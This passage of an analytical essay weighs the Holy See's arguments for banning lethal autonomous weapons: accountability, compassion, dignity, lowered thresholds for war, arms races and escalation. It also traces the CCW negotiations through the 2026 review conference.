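The CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (*Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). The report adds that armed forces should operate these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". According to Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties adopted in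 2019 added one principle to the 2018 list.

So states accepted Jurkovič's premise that responsibility must stay with people, but not his conclusion that this rules out the weapons. They also didn't say whether the colonel, the programmer or the government should answer for the pipe lorry. The principles aren't binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the CCW's review conference extended the GGE's work on a regulatory text to 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the text should bind states.

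Together, these replies make a total lack of accountability look avoidable. They do less to answer a psychological worry in the 2016 paper, that technology keeps people from feeling the gravity of what they do. A colonel could be fully liable in law and still feel very little about five people she never saw. The mission compared LAWS to social networks, where people abuse others without realising the damage. According to Human Rights Watch, Popes Francis and Leo have since made a similar argument, that politicians and military leaders escape the moral weight of killing when algorithms do it.

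### Mercy and revenge

Jurkovič called this loss of feeling in war "dehumanization" but did little to explain the term. In 2015 the mission had built on Levinas's idea of the face-to-face encounter to argue that human presence on a battlefield allows for empathy, dialogue and eventually reconciliation. It compared armed machines to psychopaths because signs of suffering do not move them.

It also anticipated the reply that engineers could program a machine to detect emotion and behave kindly. It said that empathy means sharing another person's burden, and in 2016 it added that a machine has no body in which to feel what the other feels. Even if this is true, it matters little to an enemy who is surrendering, because a machine that reliably recognised surrender would spare him as surely as a compassionate soldier would.

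Compassion makes more difference when the law allows a soldier to fire. George Orwell described such a case in his 1943 essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War*. A man ran along the top of an enemy trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a weapon that followed the law could have killed him. The mission's argument therefore doesn't depend on machines breaking the law. It has less force against weapons that replace artillery, because gunners rarely see the people they fire at.

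It is uncertain how often soldiers show this kind of restraint. Archbishop Tomasi told the CCW in 2014 that studies of soldiers' experiences support the idea of an innate aversion to killing, but he named none of them. The best-known source for the idea is *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. The historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notes showed no sign of the data needed to support this figure.

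Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the opposite case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until its target is certain. He added that it does not kill from fear or revenge, and that it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. He relied on an anonymous survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

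In 2015 the mission answered the argument about emotion by saying that soldiers with serious training in the law and in human values can reduce the barbarity of war. It called this "demonstrable" but cited no evidence, though some exists. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment*, assessed a course for an American brigade in Iraq, in which officers led discussions of film clips. They surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and a separate random sample of 421 three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

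That is a large improvement, but the study had no untrained comparison group and relied on what soldiers said about themselves. Violence in Iraq was falling at the time, which may explain part of the improvement. Even after training, 41% of the soldiers didn't say they would report a comrade.

Arkin's evidence shows that soldiers behave badly, but not that autonomous weapons would behave better. Much of the misconduct in his survey happens at close quarters, in searches and at checkpoints, and a loitering weapon wouldn't replace the soldiers who do that work. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the argument as supporting the weapons on the condition that robots reduce war crimes.

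A government that wanted a massacre could also use autonomous weapons that weren't programmed to refuse the order. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the survivors and arranged their rescue. Arkin's robots wouldn't have taken revenge for dead comrades, but they wouldn't have stopped the massacre either unless someone had programmed them to.

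Armies could, however, keep some of the compassion the mission valued and some of the restraint Arkin hoped for. A soldier could approve each strike while software blocks any attack on an obviously protected target. The mission could accept this arrangement, since a person would still supervise the weapon.

### Dignity, bombs and mines

Dehumanisation can also mean treating the victim as data, which was Abi Ghanem and Saldi's complaint about the "set of numbers". As stated, the complaint would also apply to a hospital scanner, which represents a patient as numbers, yet nobody thinks the scanner insults the patient. The degrading act could instead be people's decision to let such numbers determine whether someone dies.

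Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, made this better version of the argument. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death. He later argued that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object, because nobody considers at the time whether the killing could be avoided, and the victim has no human to appeal to. Heyns thought that the people in whose name the weapon kills also lose some dignity, because they give up a decision they should make themselves.

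Critics reply that victims of ordinary weapons are no better off. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, concluded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that LAWS can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in this respect. She also noted that "dignity" has several meanings. In Catholic teaching, for example, nobody can lose the dignity that God gives, so using a weapon against someone can fail to respect that dignity but cannot take it away.

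Sparrow argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy, or even convey disrespect. Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, who had argued a year earlier that these weapons do not act for the right reasons, rejected Sparrow's argument in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016). They called the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory".

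The comparison with mines does little to weaken Jurkovič's argument. In 2016 he counted antipersonnel mines among the weapons that states had regulated too late, and Sparrow had argued in 2007 that mines show disrespect because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Artillery is a harder case because a gunner who shells a wood at night may kill people whom nobody has seen or identified, and most states regard this as an ordinary part of war.

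Heyns's point about deliberation suggests a reply. Somebody chose that wood that night for a reason that an officer could later explain to the relatives, whereas the colonel can tell the farm workers' families only that her weapon was searching for lorries of a certain shape. But this is a difference of degree. A heavy barrage over a wide area may involve less thought about its victims than using an autonomous weapon to hunt tanks for ten minutes in an empty desert.

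So the argument from dignity seems to add little if the human decision was specific enough. Sharkey advised using dignity alongside other objections, as Jurkovič did.

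## Would autonomous weapons make war more likely and start an arms race?

Even if an autonomous weapon kept perfect records and killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, governments that owned it might go to war more readily, and their rivals might rush to copy it. Jurkovič raised the first worry in April 2016, when he said that LAWS, instead of helping to defend peace, "are turning into a progressive incitement to war". His mission had been more cautious in the 2016 working paper from de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's booklet, writing only that an accumulation of robotic arms "could turn into" such an incitement.

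### The price of using force

Jurkovič didn't explain how the incitement would work, but his mission had done so in 2015, before he arrived. It wrote that LAWS could make conflict more likely because the side using them loses no lives and can build them fairly cheaply. It added that leaders would find it easier to order attacks and targeted killings if they could blame a malfunction and escape the law. Abi Ghanem and Saldi argued in their 2017 editorial that a government answering to voters and the media can justify the loss of a robot much more easily than the loss of a soldier. If all this is right, governments will have less reason to avoid force and will probably use it more often.

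A hypothetical government is considering a raid on a militia camp in a neighbouring country. The figures here are invented and measure political gain and loss.

| | Sending soldiers | Sending autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from destroying the camp | +60 | +60 |
| Deaths among its own soldiers | −80 | 0 |
| Lost equipment | −10 | −15 |
| Result if nobody hits back | −30 | +45 |
| Retaliation (a 50% chance of damage worth 120) | −60 | −60 |
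| Result with retaliation | −90 | −15 |

If nobody can hit back, a government with autonomous weapons would order a raid it would otherwise have rejected. A neighbour that can retaliate deters the government again, because missiles landing on its cities do the same damage whether soldiers or machines carried out the raid. Deniability weakens that deterrent. If the government thinks it can pass the raid off as someone else's, and that this halves the chance of retaliation, the expected damage from retaliation falls to 30 points and the raid is worth 15.

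The argument is therefore strongest for attacks on people who can't hit back, such as militias and weak states. The table leaves out the people who would die in the camp. The government gave no weight to anyone else's lives but held back out of fear for its own soldiers, and autonomous weapons remove that fear.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, made a well-known reply in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that the objection would count against any technology that protects soldiers, including body armour and field hospitals, which nobody wants to ban. They also thought it morally dubious to leave soldiers in avoidable danger so that their leaders will hesitate to go to war, since this uses the soldiers as hostages.

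Most of the threshold argument applies to any weapon without a crew, whether or not a person picks the targets. A defender of Jurkovič could answer that LAWS remove a soldier's risk while armour only reduces it, but remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles remove it too. With autonomy, a government also doesn't need a pilot for every drone, so it can attack in more places at once, and it can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio links.

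Using force with less risk to soldiers would also make justified wars easier to fight. The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993 were one reason the United States stayed out of Rwanda the following year, while militias killed more than half a million people.

### Do governments with safer weapons fight more?

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from Libya. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign there was exempt from the law that limits military action without congressional approval to sixty days. One of its reasons was that American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. The low risk to those forces helped the administration avoid a legal check on war, much as the mission feared, although the campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones.

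Other evidence suggests that machines can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had security professionals play out similar crises. Those who lost a drone tended to respond less forcefully than those who lost a crewed aircraft. Governments may therefore use force more often with machines but escalate less when they lose them.

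Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the weapons are spreading. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) describes growing alarm over the use of LAWS in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that some armed drones have already struck targets independently, but only in select cases, and that no army has deployed them widely.

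This is weak evidence about whether autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a large army and kept fighting despite enormous casualties, so autonomous drones can't explain why that war began. To test the threshold argument, researchers would need cases in which a government attacked only because it had these weapons, and governments seldom publish their reasons. António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, were therefore making a forecast when they warned in August 2026 against weapons that "make it easier to wage war" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

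### Arms races, trust and poorer countries

In November 2018 Jurkovič told the CCW's parties that they had "an imperative duty to act promptly" to prevent an arms race and a rise in inequality and instability, as Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reported. His mission had argued two years earlier that no balance of forces can last because computing improves so fast, so each side will keep pursuing the latest advance. Abi Ghanem and Saldi expected such a race to be faster and much harder to control than the nuclear one.

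They also used the term "security dilemma", which political scientists use for a situation in which states arm only to defend themselves but alarm their neighbours. The neighbours then arm too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Autonomous weapons probably make the dilemma worse, because nobody can judge them from outside. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but two drones that look identical may run very different software, so a cautious general will assume the worst about the other side's drones.

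There are signs of a race. In early 2026 the United States was moving quickly to carry out a policy of accelerating AI, including autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). But governments also want AI for intelligence, logistics and their economies, so a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would slow only part of the competition.

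In 2016, Jurkovič developed this argument mainly by saying that stockpiles of LAWS could undermine the trust between nations on which peace depends. The working paper's reason is that one nation could hardly trust another that can constantly watch it and strike it without risk. In 2015, the mission also predicted that small surveillance robots would cross borders in tense periods and provoke counter-attacks. Something like this happened in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland called for consultations with its allies, but nobody counter-attacked.

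The argument about inequality is less consistent. The mission thought rich countries would gain most from robotic weapons and could easily violate the airspace of poorer ones. In the same passage, it warned that some armed robots are cheap enough to spread uncontrollably. Both could happen if rich states owned the best systems and everyone else bought simple ones, but cheap weapons can also narrow the military gap between rich and poor countries.

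In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to damage bombers that would cost far more to replace than the drones. People planned the attack and chose the targets, so these weren't lethal autonomous weapons, but similar drones with better software would presumably also favour the poorer side.

The mission's other economic complaint, that an arms race takes money from health and education, applies to all military spending. How strongly it counts against LAWS depends on whether they add to military budgets or replace more expensive weapons. A state that bought drones instead of fighter jets might have more left for hospitals, unless its rivals' purchases led it to buy both.

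### Could the weapons keep the peace?

Some military planners expect autonomous weapons to prevent wars. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. If thousands of cheap machines can sink an invasion fleet, an attacker would expect greater losses and may decide not to invade. This form of deterrence doesn't require threatening anyone's cities.

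The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that speed could undo this benefit. They imagined two swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range during a crisis. Neither side can wait for a person to study an ambiguous signal, because the swarm that fires second may not survive. One swarm's software could mistake a flash of sunlight for a rocket launch and fire, and the other would fire back within seconds. They compared this to stock market crashes in which trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can follow. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel mistaken sales, but no authority can step in this way between two hostile armies.

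*When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, considered both faster fighting and reduced human control. A government that expects to lose within minutes of the first shot has a strong reason to shoot first. Horowitz was more cautious about how far states would go, partly because commanders have good reasons to avoid weapons they can't rely on. Their reluctance offers some protection in peacetime, but it might not last long in a war that a government is losing.

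A wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives some support to these fears. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. They also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since risking soldiers' lives shows that a government is serious. One game can't establish how real governments would behave, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding autonomous weapons strengthens deterrence.

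Jurkovič doesn't make this argument about speed in his speeches, although his mission had worried in 2015 that fast machines would end up dictating military policy. The Holy See has since adopted it, warning in a November 2026 working paper that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause uncontrollable escalation, as Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports. The speed argument is a better case for rules on autonomy than the threshold argument, because remotely piloted drones don't raise the same problem.

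### Terrorism and "false security"

In 2016 Jurkovič also argued that LAWS "are not able to fight against the current scourge of terrorism". He said the real fight was for justice, human rights, minority rights, political participation and development, and that powerful weapons would not win it. The mission claimed in its paper that since the 1950s advanced weapons had never resolved a conflict with determined groups that know their own terrain.

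Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 fits his phrase "false security". Israel had lined the Gaza border with sensors and remotely controlled machine guns. Hamas disabled much of this equipment with cheap drones and snipers, then broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers. But Israel's Iron Dome interceptors have stopped thousands of crude rockets since 2011, so expensive technology does protect people against some simple attacks. Bombing also helped local ground forces drive Islamic State out of Mosul and Raqqa in 2017, though the group survived as an insurgency.

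Jurkovič was probably right that no weapon can remove the causes of terrorism. But that is also true of submarines, and it isn't a reason to ban either. It is a reply to people who promote LAWS as a solution to terrorism, and it supports spending the money on something else. In the same paper, the mission raised the more direct concern that terrorists might hack the weapons or get hold of them.

### Acting before a tragedy

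In a November 2018 speech, Jurkovič repeated his call for states to ban LAWS before a tragedy occurs. According to a Catholic News Service report carried by Crux, the Vatican considered precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome". Jurkovič asked the CCW to prohibit LAWS as it had prohibited other weapons. The report gave the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, but states negotiated both outside the CCW.

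A better precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, which Catholic Review lists among the convention's existing protocols. In October 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army was using them widely in war, though a Chinese company had begun to offer one for sale. The ban seems to have held, so preventive action can work in this forum.

That ban was much easier to accept than one on LAWS would be, because armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in almost every kind of fighting. The Hague conference of 1899, which also produced the Martens clause, is a less encouraging precedent. States agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but most of the major military powers did not join when the ban was renewed in 1907,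 when flight was starting to look useful.

Jurkovič's appeal also came too late to prevent some weapons. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon that attacks enemy radars, dates from the 1990s. States that already own such weapons would have to give them up under a total ban. In 2016, prevention was a more realistic aim for weapons that target people, but there was little time left. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected human targets without an operator.

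Anderson and Waxman doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. They expected autonomy to grow in small steps, with no obvious point at which a weapon becomes forbidden, and thought the least scrupulous states would ignore the rule while others obeyed it. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a state could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one by changing its software.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. States would keep tamper-proof records of each attack, and inspectors could later check that a person had authorised it. The records would also provide the traceability Jurkovič asked for. But the scheme would depend on states opening military records to outsiders, and it could expose cheating only after an attack.

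### What became of the call for a ban

Campaigners counted 26 states in favour of a ban in April 2018, including the Holy See. China was on the list but wanted to ban only the weapons' use, not their development. The talks were stuck by the time of the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Monsignor John Putzer, then running the mission, expressed the Holy See's disappointment and called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision", according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021).

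Support for some kind of treaty kept growing. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the next review conference, in November 2026. Some of those states do not want a complete ban, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 26.

The GGE adopted its final report on 3 September 2026. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, considered it heavily watered down. InfoVaticana reports that the Holy See took the report as a starting point for its own paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, and argued that states now knew enough to agree on a concrete framework. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) dates the paper to 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end.

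The Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using LAWS while states negotiated a binding agreement. It would ban systems that target human beings or that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", and would regulate the rest. This ban is narrower than what Jurkovič asked for, because it could allow a weapon that only shoots down incoming shells. But the clause about accidents is stricter than humanitarian law, whose proportionality rule allows some expected civilian deaths, while the Holy See's rule apparently would not. It is also unclear whether a weapon that attacks tanks counts as targeting the people inside.

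The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority first backed a binding protocol by 2028, then conceded overnight. In the text, "protocol" became "an instrument". Russia objected to "negotiate", and by half past three in the morning the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. States accepted that wording after four o'clock on Saturday 21 November and extended the talks to 2028.

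Chronicle.lu reports that the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. It was a defeat for the Holy See on nearly every point, because states agreed to neither the moratorium nor the ban on weapons that target people. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. ABC News reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

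Løvold concludes that serious states will have to seek a treaty elsewhere. States did this for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both on Jurkovič's list of weapons that were addressed late. Those treaties came quickly once willing states stopped waiting for the rest, but Russia and the United States joined neither. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In October 2025 the Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty were "of grave concern".
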